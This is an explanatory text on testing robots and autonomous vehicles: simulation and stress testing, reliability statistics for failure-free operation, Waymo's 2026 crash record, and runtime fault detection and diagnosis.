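*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers who notice odd behaviour in the field go back to simulation to recreate and understand it. In the field, developers can test a second copy of the system with little interference to the working one. Testing the working system is more realistic but raises questions of safety and privacy.

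Replaying recorded sensor data takes few resources, but the system's decisions don't affect the data it receives next, a limitation that *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls the "causal gap". If the delivery robot decides to swerve in such an open-loop test, the recording continues as if it had driven straight. A closed-loop test feeds each decision back into a simulated street, so a small steering error can grow over several seconds into a collision.

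### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct. The oracle is simple for a program that sorts names. But when the delivery robot meets a sofa on the pavement, it can reasonably pass on the left, pass on the right or wait, so a tester who expects one particular path will reject good behaviour.

Collisions are easy to judge, but a test that counts only collisions can miss other faults. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and counted a case as a failure only if there was a collision. The system passed the test in which another car cuts in front, although it overreacted in 81% of the cases. On a busy road, overreacting might annoy the drivers behind or cause one of them to hit the vehicle.

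Testers can find faults by writing down properties that every acceptable run must have, then checking the log of each run against them. For the delivery robot, a property might be that it never exceeds walking pace within a metre of a person. This check works whichever route the robot chooses.

Metamorphic testing is another way to find faults when the correct output is unknown. The tester runs the system twice on related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. Suppose a robot's perception software finds three pedestrians in a laser scan. The tester adds a few stray points far behind a wall and runs it again. If the software now finds only two pedestrians, at least one of the counts is wrong, even if nobody knows how many people were there.

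Testers need to choose the metamorphic relation carefully. A mirrored image should give mirrored pedestrians, but mirroring a whole street also puts traffic on the wrong side, so the planner may be right to behave differently. Metamorphic testing also misses consistent mistakes, such as overlooking the same pedestrian in both the original and altered scans.

### Sending a rover requests at the wrong time

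In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues used property checks to test Dala, an experimental planetary rover at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. They tested its functional layer, which is next to the hardware. The layer above can send a request at any time, even when carrying it out would be dangerous. The functional layer should then reject the request or interrupt a conflicting activity.

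The researchers defined 21 safety properties. For example, a module must have completed an initialisation request before it carries out any activity, and some pairs of activities must never run together. For a property of the first kind, the oracle checks whether the precondition held at the time of each request in the log. If the software accepted a request when the precondition did not hold, the protection failed. Rejecting a request when the precondition did hold also counts as wrong.

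They then wrote one valid script for a typical mission, in which the rover drives to set positions, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. A program produced 300 variants of it by randomly deleting a request, inserting an extra one or swapping two, and 293 of them would run. Mutating scripts this way is a form of fault injection, which engineers also use to test a system's ability to recover. The researchers used a simulated rover because the mutated scripts could make a real one behave very dangerously. The runs took about 25 hours and the checks about 30 minutes. Adding a property later meant repeating only the checks.

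One experiment compared three versions of the software. A run counted as bad if the software hung or the oracle found a wrong acceptance or rejection. The established version had 76 bad runs. The first version of a rewrite, meant to add protections using a formal design tool, had 80, and a corrected version had 12.

In the first rewrite, one family of protections never worked because the developers had accidentally left the relevant connector out of the model. In the corrected version, one run hung because a fault in the code generator had produced a program that did not match the model the developers had formally proved.

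The oracle was wrong about the other 11 bad runs of the corrected version. It recorded only the requests and replies at the software's interface, so it could put two nearly simultaneous events in the wrong order. Powell and colleagues spotted these mistakes because the verdicts looked odd. They acknowledge that the same problem could make a dangerous acceptance look correct, in which case nobody would have a reason to investigate.

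### Searching instead of listing

Suppose a tester describes a scenario with a reversing car by six numbers, such as the car's speed, its starting time and the width of the driveway. Even without rain or a second car, ten values for each number give a million scenarios, most of which would be uneventful.

One remedy is to vary fewer parameters and concentrate on the dangerous values. Liu and colleagues reduced the cut-in manoeuvre to two numbers, the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. They took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and rated each combination by how hard the automated car would have to brake. Their 36 test cases covered the risky combinations more densely and left out any that required harder braking than human drivers had achieved in the recordings. They built similar tests for 13 other driving skills. The Autoware driving system passed 6 of the 14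 tests. In the test where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing, 79% of the cases ended in a collision.

A computer can also use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, a method called falsification. It measures how close each run came to failure, for example by the smallest gap between the robot and the car, and then varies the runs that came closest. A near miss of 40 centimetres may lead to one of 15 centimetres and then to a collision. Falsification scales to large systems because it does not try to cover every case, but for the same reason it cannot prove that no failures exist.

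Searching for the worst case tends to turn up absurd failures. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid it. They therefore look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop:

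1. A search program picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step.
2. The simulator applies it, and the system under test reacts.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and reports whether a failure occurred.
4. The search program uses this feedback to choose better disturbances, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

The reward at each step is typically the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reflects how likely the whole sequence is. A run that ends without a failure gets a penalty, which can grow with the distance by which the system avoided a collision. Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, and gave the ACAS X developers the near-collisions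 they found.

For years, researchers mostly tried these methods on simple academic driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied them to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, a car cuts in while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random errors produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.

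The search program was trying to cause crashes, so this percentage is not the crash rate to expect in normal driving. The program had also settled on a single pattern of rather improbable errors. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, found only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The other five are the ones worth investigating, because Warner and colleagues attribute them to the planner.

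### Making rare crashes frequent

Stress testing finds failures without showing how often they would happen. Ordinary random simulation does show this, but only if crashes occur often enough to count. Importance sampling combines the two. The tester makes dangerous events more frequent, then gives each crash a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

P(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

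Here *n* is the number of runs, and *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *xᵢ* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The run has natural probability *p*(*xᵢ*) and probability *q*(*xᵢ*) in the exaggerated simulation.

Suppose a car reverses out 1 in every 1,000 times the delivery robot passes a driveway, and the robot hits 2% of those cars. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000 passes. In 10,000 ordinary simulated passes, the tester would probably see no crash at all. If the simulator instead makes a car reverse out half the time, 10,000 passes give about 5,000 reversing cars and 100 crashes. The tester weights each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate, now based on 100 crashes, is 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

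The method requires that every kind of crash that can happen naturally can also happen in the exaggerated simulation. If the simulator never lets a van reverse out, the estimate omits collisions with reversing vans, and the omission can't be detected from the result. Long runs are also a problem because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. If the simulator changes the traffic's behaviour at every step, a few runs can end up with enormous weights and dominate the estimate.

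In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested autonomous vehicles among cars that drove naturally, except that a neural network occasionally made a selected car do something hostile, such as cutting in. Training the network was difficult because dangerous events are rare in ordinary traffic, so the researchers deleted the uneventful moments from the training data. In one experiment, this removed 99.78% of all time steps.

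An automated car on a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway crashed about once in 6 million runs in natural traffic and once in 300 in hostile traffic. After reweighting, the two estimates agreed to within the precision of the experiment. Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 runs in hostile traffic, instead of 190 million in natural traffic, to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. They also drove a real car running Autoware among virtual traffic on two test tracks. On one track 156 runs, and on the other 117, replaced more than 20 million each, a speed-up of over 100,000 times.

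These speed-ups are impressive, but they depend on a traffic model. The method gives the same answer as a vast number of ordinary runs in the same simulator, so it also reproduces the simulator's errors. The experiments varied the traffic and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, from the same group, addresses part of this problem. Its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Driving among them, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as a person. In the tests, it also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers then corrected. Autoware is a research platform, so its crash rate is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

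### Simulators that learn from video

Older simulators draw their scenes from hand-built models. A learned world model is a neural network that generates what the sensors would record next, given what the vehicle does. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, built one on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces both camera images and laser scans. Its engineers can use plain language to request scenes with a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. The company's announcement gives no figures on how accurately its cars' behaviour in these scenes predicts their behaviour on a road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide the generation of simulated ones, which should make the simulated crashes more realistic.

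*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) provides some evidence that a world model used to test a driving planner is accurate. When the simulated car followed the paths of human drivers through 90 recorded events, it completed all of them, so the simulator was not causing failures by itself. The planner also made the same decision to go or stop in 99.0% of comparisons between a real image and its generated counterpart. However, the other road users in this simulation follow their recorded paths, so they cannot brake or swerve in response to the planner.

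*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares simulation with real driving more directly. It reports that Xiaomi's simulator ranked six versions of the company's driving software in the same order as tests with real vehicles did. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. This is the right kind of test, but six versions are very few. By the usual statistical formula, a correlation of 0.84 among six versions is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.98. A correct ranking also does not show that the simulated failure rates are right.

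### When the simulator is wrong

Faults in a simulator can hide real failures or produce false ones. If a simulated range finder returns clean readings from a wet pavement, the tester will miss failures that real puddles cause. If simulated tyres grip too weakly, the simulated robot will hit bins that the real one would avoid, and engineers may spend weeks correcting a fault that does not exist. Caldas and colleagues note that robot developers often prefer real experiments because simulators do not reproduce the physical world well enough. Powell and colleagues conclude that simulation cannot fully replace tests on the real rover, which reveal timing problems and sensor inaccuracies that are hard to model.

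A search makes this worse because it moves towards the failures that are easiest to find, and those may come from a flaw in the simulator. Repeating a failure in simulation is only a partial check. When Warner and colleagues moved the point where the car cuts in by five metres in either direction, the truck crashed in every new run. The failures therefore also occur in similar simulated scenes, but a real truck might not crash. The natural next step is to stage the scenario on a track, if that is safe enough.

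Tests in a learned simulator can miss faults if the system was also trained there. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can use the same model for training and evaluation, as Xiaomi does with its world model. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step back when a vehicle approaches, driving software trained among them could learn to rely on this, and tests in the same simulator would not reveal the fault. The final evaluation should therefore use a different simulator or, better, real vehicles.

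### Coverage and corrections

Testers decide when to stop by measuring coverage, which here means the share of a list of items that their tests have exercised. (Coverage in fault tolerance is an unrelated measure.) The list might contain lines of code, combinations of weather and road type, or kinds of collision. The 14 skills that Liu and colleagues tested correspond to collision types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but the tests don't necessarily cover 63.3% of the risk, because a skill can fail in a way that none of its test cases triggers.

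Coverage measures usually count every item equally, but risk depends on how often a situation occurs and how badly it can end. A tester who has covered 999 of 1,000 situations may have missed one that the robot meets every winter afternoon, such as a crossing in low sun. Researchers have begun to propose coverage measures for learned simulators, such as *WM-Cov* (2026), but a measure is useful only if higher scores correlate with fewer failures on the road.

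Many testers try to cover unusual situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues against focusing only on these. It cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme limited to unusual situations would therefore miss most crashes. This doesn't mean such situations are safe, since most driving takes place in ordinary conditions.

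Correcting a fault found by a test can introduce another. The first rewrite of the Dala software, which was meant to make the rover safer, hung in 42 of its 293 runs. Retraining a neural network is even riskier. Developers therefore repeat their old tests after every change, which is called regression testing.

However, old tests mainly catch faults that have already been found. Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side and searches for likely sequences of events in which one fails and the other does not. Engineers can use it to compare a corrected version with its predecessor and search for what the correction broke, but they have to repeat the search after each new correction.

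## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Suppose the delivery robot has passed its tests and then works on the street for 1,000 hours without hitting anything. A run without failures is the best result operational testing can give, and engineers can calculate how low a failure rate it supports. Demonstrating the low failure rates that people expect of aircraft and cars requires extremely long runs.

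### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* failures per hour. If a test of *T* hours is divided into *n* short intervals, each with a failure probability of *λT*/*n*, the probability that the system completes the test without failing is (1 − *λT*/*n*)ⁿ. This approaches exp(−*λT*) as the intervals get shorter. A system with a higher failure rate is less likely to complete the test without failing.

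The developers want to claim that the true rate is below *λ*. They choose a small probability *α* that a system failing at rate *λ* would pass by luck, and set exp(−*λT*) = *α*. This gives

*T* = −ln(*α*)/*λ*

For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is about 3, so the test must last about 3/*λ* hours. The robot must run for 30,000 hours without a collision to support a claim of less than one collision in 10,000 hours. Its 1,000 hours support only a claim of less than one in 333 hours.

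The failure rate is constant only if neither the system nor its use changes during the test. The test must also be representative, with the same mix of streets, weather and people as real use, and somebody has to notice every failure.

US aviation rules have required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, although the figure excluded software faults. Demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the requirement is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

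*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this calculation to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so autonomous cars would have to drive about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

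An autonomous car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for more realistic goals.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
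| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. A 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

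In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the resulting estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because a manufacturer isn't limited to 100 cars. He calculated that it would take 14 years with 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year. Strigini (2025) replied in the same thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence is being collected.

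### Correcting faults during the test

Developers normally correct a fault when a test exposes it, so the system should improve during testing. Reliability growth models estimate the latest version's reliability from the times between successive failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined whether such models could shorten the test enough.

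Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the level needed for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs per second, that level is about 3 failures per million billion inputs. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues so far beyond the data.

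Littlewood and Strigini explain that some faults cause failures much more often than others, and testers tend to find those first. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and correcting each one improves the system less. In data from one command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

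Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the required test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so its test would be no shorter. Simulating rare events can also reduce the number of runs, but the estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the simulator. Using redundant versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone has to show that they rarely fail together.

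Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither: accepting a less demanding requirement, or giving up measuring reliability by experiment.

### What prior evidence adds

The formula for failure-free testing does not account for what the developers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Passing a test of length *T* then multiplies the weight of each rate *λ* by exp(−*λT*), the probability that a system with that rate would have passed.

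Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work roughly like earlier experience of *a* failures in *b* hours. (The technical name is a gamma distribution.) After *T* hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

((*b* + *T*)/(*b* + *T* + *t*))ᵃ

To represent an observer who knows nothing about the rate, they treat all rates as equally plausible, which corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The probability is then *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a collision, the delivery robot has a 50% chance of avoiding one for another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of avoiding one for another million. This prior also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*T*, which matches the earlier result.

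With a different prior, the same 1,000 hours of testing can give a 50% chance of surviving a million hours instead of 0.1%. But in two such cases that Littlewood and Strigini work out, the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8% and 49.9% before the test began, so the test raised it very little.

Testing is more useful for finding out whether a design is badly flawed. Suppose a car's design is either sound, with one serious crash per billion miles, or flawed, with one per 10 million. The car then drives 30 million miles without a serious crash. A sound design has a 97% chance of doing this, and a flawed one has a 5% chance.

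| Probability of a flawed design before the test | After the test |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 49% |

An optimist and a sceptic can therefore see the same clean record and disagree about whether to deploy the car. The example also leaves out intermediate designs. A car with one serious crash per 100 million miles would pass this test 74% of the time, so a pass does little to rule out that crash rate.

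A strong prior needs its own justification, which can come from the record of the development method. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all *n* of its past projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability of success in the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, provided the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could measure this resemblance for software. In a 2025 post, Strigini added that starting from complete ignorance is unrealistic, since nobody would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions, but he still finds that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

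Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reassessed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stood by its main point. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the system at Sizewell B twenty years earlier. The limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system and the available evidence, and they rejected the common reading of their first paper that nobody can ever demonstrate better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

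Littlewood and Strigini argue that comparing development practices means asking which ones lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They are answering engineers who think it pointless to assign probabilities to design faults and would rather demand better practices. Their argument seems right, but it doesn't make the probabilities any easier to obtain. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

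### Situations that nobody has met yet

A failure-free run on real streets needs no list of situations, because unfamiliar ones turn up in the test as often as they do in use. A test programme built from a list has no such advantage, and its developers need to know how much of the robot's future lies outside the list. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an answer:

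P(next situation is of a new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of observations)

Suppose the delivery robots have logged 10,000 encounters that made them slow down or replan, and engineers have sorted these into 400 kinds. Dogs on long leads appear 600 times, while 50 of the kinds, such as a burst water main, appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

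To see why, suppose we remove one encounter at random from the log. The remaining 9,999 include no other of its kind only if it was one of the 50 whose kind appeared only once. The next encounter on the street has nearly the same chance of being of a kind not in the log.

If the fleet has 2,000 encounters a day, about ten on the first day will be of new kinds. Most of these will be harmless. Suppose the owners allow one collision per million encounters. Even if the robots handle all 400 known kinds perfectly, they can collide in at most one in 5,000 encounters of new kinds, because new kinds make up 0.005 of all encounters and 0.005 × 1/5,000 is one in a million. Tests of the known kinds cannot show that the robots will collide this rarely in new ones.

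The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that the mix of encounters stays the same. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into kinds. If they count each breed of dog as a separate kind, the number of kinds seen once will rise even though the street has not changed. The estimate is therefore most useful for tracking a trend while the categories stay fixed.

### New software and new cities

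An updated robot is slightly different from the system that drove the earlier miles. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that only a long run without failures provides confidence that a correction has not increased it. They report that for some large systems, corrections eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

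Resetting the mile count to zero after every update would be too strict if the developers changed only the colour of a warning light. But counting all the old miles in full would overstate the evidence, because an update can introduce new faults. If there is a 10% chance that an update introduced a fault serious enough to make the safety claim false, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 90% on the update's first day, however far the previous version drove.

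Moving to a new city exposes the same software to different conditions, so a fault that was dormant in Phoenix may become active in a city with snow. Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Thomas (2016) made the same point about cars in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures. Another engineer had calculated that 100 cars could demonstrate a human-level crash rate in a year, and Thomas added that they would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

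### The driverless record in 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles with people ready to take over. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table gives Waymo's crash rates per million miles and its benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas.

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human | Serious or fatal crashes, Waymo | Serious or fatal crashes, human |
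|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, counting crashes regardless of fault. The rates imply about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had over 1,000. This difference is too large to be due to chance, so the main uncertainty is whether the benchmark is fair.

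Waymo built the benchmark from police records, adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and left out motorways. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that last correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* mentions two differences that are harder to correct, both of which Waymo acknowledges: these cities have almost no snow, and the comparison does not account for the time of day.

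In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo and human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

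The IIHS had to decide which crashes to count, because robotaxi companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, IIHS researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. The results also differed widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study supports Waymo's claim about injuries, but it did not check the roughly 220 million miles outside its sample. It also covers only Waymo, because other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage.

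For common crashes, the evidence is good on the streets where Waymo has driven a lot, but there is much less for newer cities. In September 2025, Waymo made no comparison for Atlanta because its cars had driven too few miles there, and it first included the city in its June 2026 analysis. The table now lists no serious or fatal crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, a clean record is much stronger evidence. Waymo's robotaxis operate in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, and most of them are not yet in the comparison.

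### Deaths

Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together and reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers, which implies about three crashes compared with about 58. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but Clubic notes that Waymo has not driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than that rate takes 275 million miles without a death, so even a fleet with no deaths over 271.3 million miles would fall just short. The combined category also does not show whether any of the three crashes was fatal. The national rate is a rough benchmark for robotaxis because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

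The fall in severe injuries can serve as prior evidence that deaths have fallen too, since many of the same collisions cause both. This inference is reasonable for familiar kinds of crash, but weaker for a rare software fault that has not yet become active and could affect every car in the fleet.

The safer the cars are, the sooner direct evidence can show that their death rate is below that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If its true death rate is 80% below the national one, it has about an 87% chance of reaching 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, enough to demonstrate a rate below the human one. At the current pace, the fleet would reach that mileage in about another year and a half. If the true reduction is only 20%, the demonstration would require the 11 billion miles given in Kalra and Paddock's table, which would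 take more than 50 years at the same pace.

Both calculations assume that the software doesn't change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update doubles the death rate relative to human drivers, and that otherwise the cars cause no deaths. Even on this favourable assumption, lowering that probability from 10% to 5% takes about 34 million miles without a death, or two months of driving by the whole fleet. A company that updates its software every month would change it again before collecting that evidence.

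## How does a running system detect a fault and recover?

Testing never removes every fault, and parts that passed every test can still break in use. A running system therefore has to detect its own errors and act before they cause harm. Engineers divide this work into detection (noticing that something is wrong), diagnosis (identifying the faulty part), and recovery.

### Checks on a running robot

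The simplest detector is a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down to zero unless a program keeps resetting it. If the delivery robot's planner normally produces a path every 0.1 seconds, engineers might set the timer to 0.5 seconds. When the planner hangs, the counter reaches zero and a separate circuit stops the wheels.

ArduPilot, a widely used open-source program for controlling drones, has a watchdog of this kind. According to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), it starts an emergency response, called a failsafe, if the main loop has not run for more than two seconds while the motors are on. If the loop still has not run after another second, ArduPilot shuts the motors down. A watchdog does not detect wrong outputs that arrive on time. For example, a planner that sends a path into a wall every 0.1 seconds will not trigger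 it, because each path resets the timer.

A reasonableness check compares a value with limits taken from physics or the manufacturer's data. If the delivery robot can't exceed 2.5 metres per second, a speed reading of 40 is wrong, and so is a position estimate that jumps five metres in 0.1 seconds. These checks need little computation, but they miss any error that looks plausible. For example, a range finder that freezes while pointing at a clear pavement keeps returning a normal distance. Engineers can catch some frozen sensors by checking that the readings vary slightly, as real measurements do, but then they have to allow for a robot that is standing still.

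Other errors appear only in the order or timing of events. Engineers can write the required order in temporal logic, the notation used in model checking, and generate a monitor that checks it during operation. For example, the formula □(waiting → ◇crossing) means that a waiting robot must eventually cross. No finite record can violate this formula, because the robot might still cross later, so the engineers add a deadline of 60 seconds. The monitor starts a clock when the robot begins to wait and reports a violation if the robot has not crossed after 60 seconds.

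A monitor follows one run of the real machine, whereas a model checker explores every run of a model. The monitor therefore needs no model of the software, but it finds a timing error only when that error occurs. It can also miss a violation if its inputs are wrong. For example, a monitor for the rule "never start while a car is in the road" will report nothing if perception has missed the car. The warning may also come too late if the monitor reports a violation only after the wheels have started. Engineers can avoid this delay by checking the request to start and blocking it if a car is detected in the road.

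### Finding the faulty part

Model-based diagnosis compares measurements with a prediction of what a healthy machine would do. The difference between the measured and predicted values is called a residual. Small residuals are normal because sensors are noisy, so engineers set a threshold and treat any residual above it as a sign of a fault.

Suppose one motor drives the delivery robot's wheels. The robot starts from rest, and the motor receives a command that should produce 1 metre per second. An encoder measures how fast the wheels turn. An inertial sensor measures acceleration, which the software adds up over time to estimate the robot's actual speed. After two seconds, the two sensors disagree. The table shows the residuals, in metres per second, for several possible causes.

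| Cause | Encoder | Inertial estimate | Encoder minus command | Inertial minus command | Encoder minus inertial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slipping wheels | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dead encoder | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Dead motor | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Faulty inertial sensor | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

If the wheels slip, the encoder reading matches the command but the robot moves too slowly. If the encoder is dead, the robot moves as commanded and only the encoder reading doesn't match. The residuals therefore distinguish these two faults, but they can't distinguish slipping wheels from a faulty inertial sensor, since both produce the same pattern. To tell those two apart, the robot needs more evidence, such as the motor current, which drops when the wheels spin freely on wet leaves.

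The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A robot that misdiagnoses a wheel slip as an inertial sensor fault will rely on the encoder, and after ten seconds its position estimate will be six metres too far along the pavement.

This method misses small faults. With a threshold of 0.2 metres per second, the robot would not detect a slip that slows it by 0.1. Lowering the threshold causes false alarms, partly because inertial errors accumulate. An acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes a speed error of 0.1 metres per second after two seconds and 0.5 after ten. The model's prediction can also be wrong. On a steep hill, a healthy robot may move more slowly than predicted, which looks like a weak motor. The table also assumes a fixed motor command. Many robots use the encoder to regulate the motor, so a dead encoder that reads zero would make the controller add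 power and the robot speed up. The prediction then has to use the power the motor actually receives.

### Why a robot cannot go back

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three ways to remove an error from a system's state. Rollback restores a state that the system saved before the error. Rollforward moves the system to a new state without the error. Compensation uses redundant information to mask the error, for instance by taking the middle value from three range finders.

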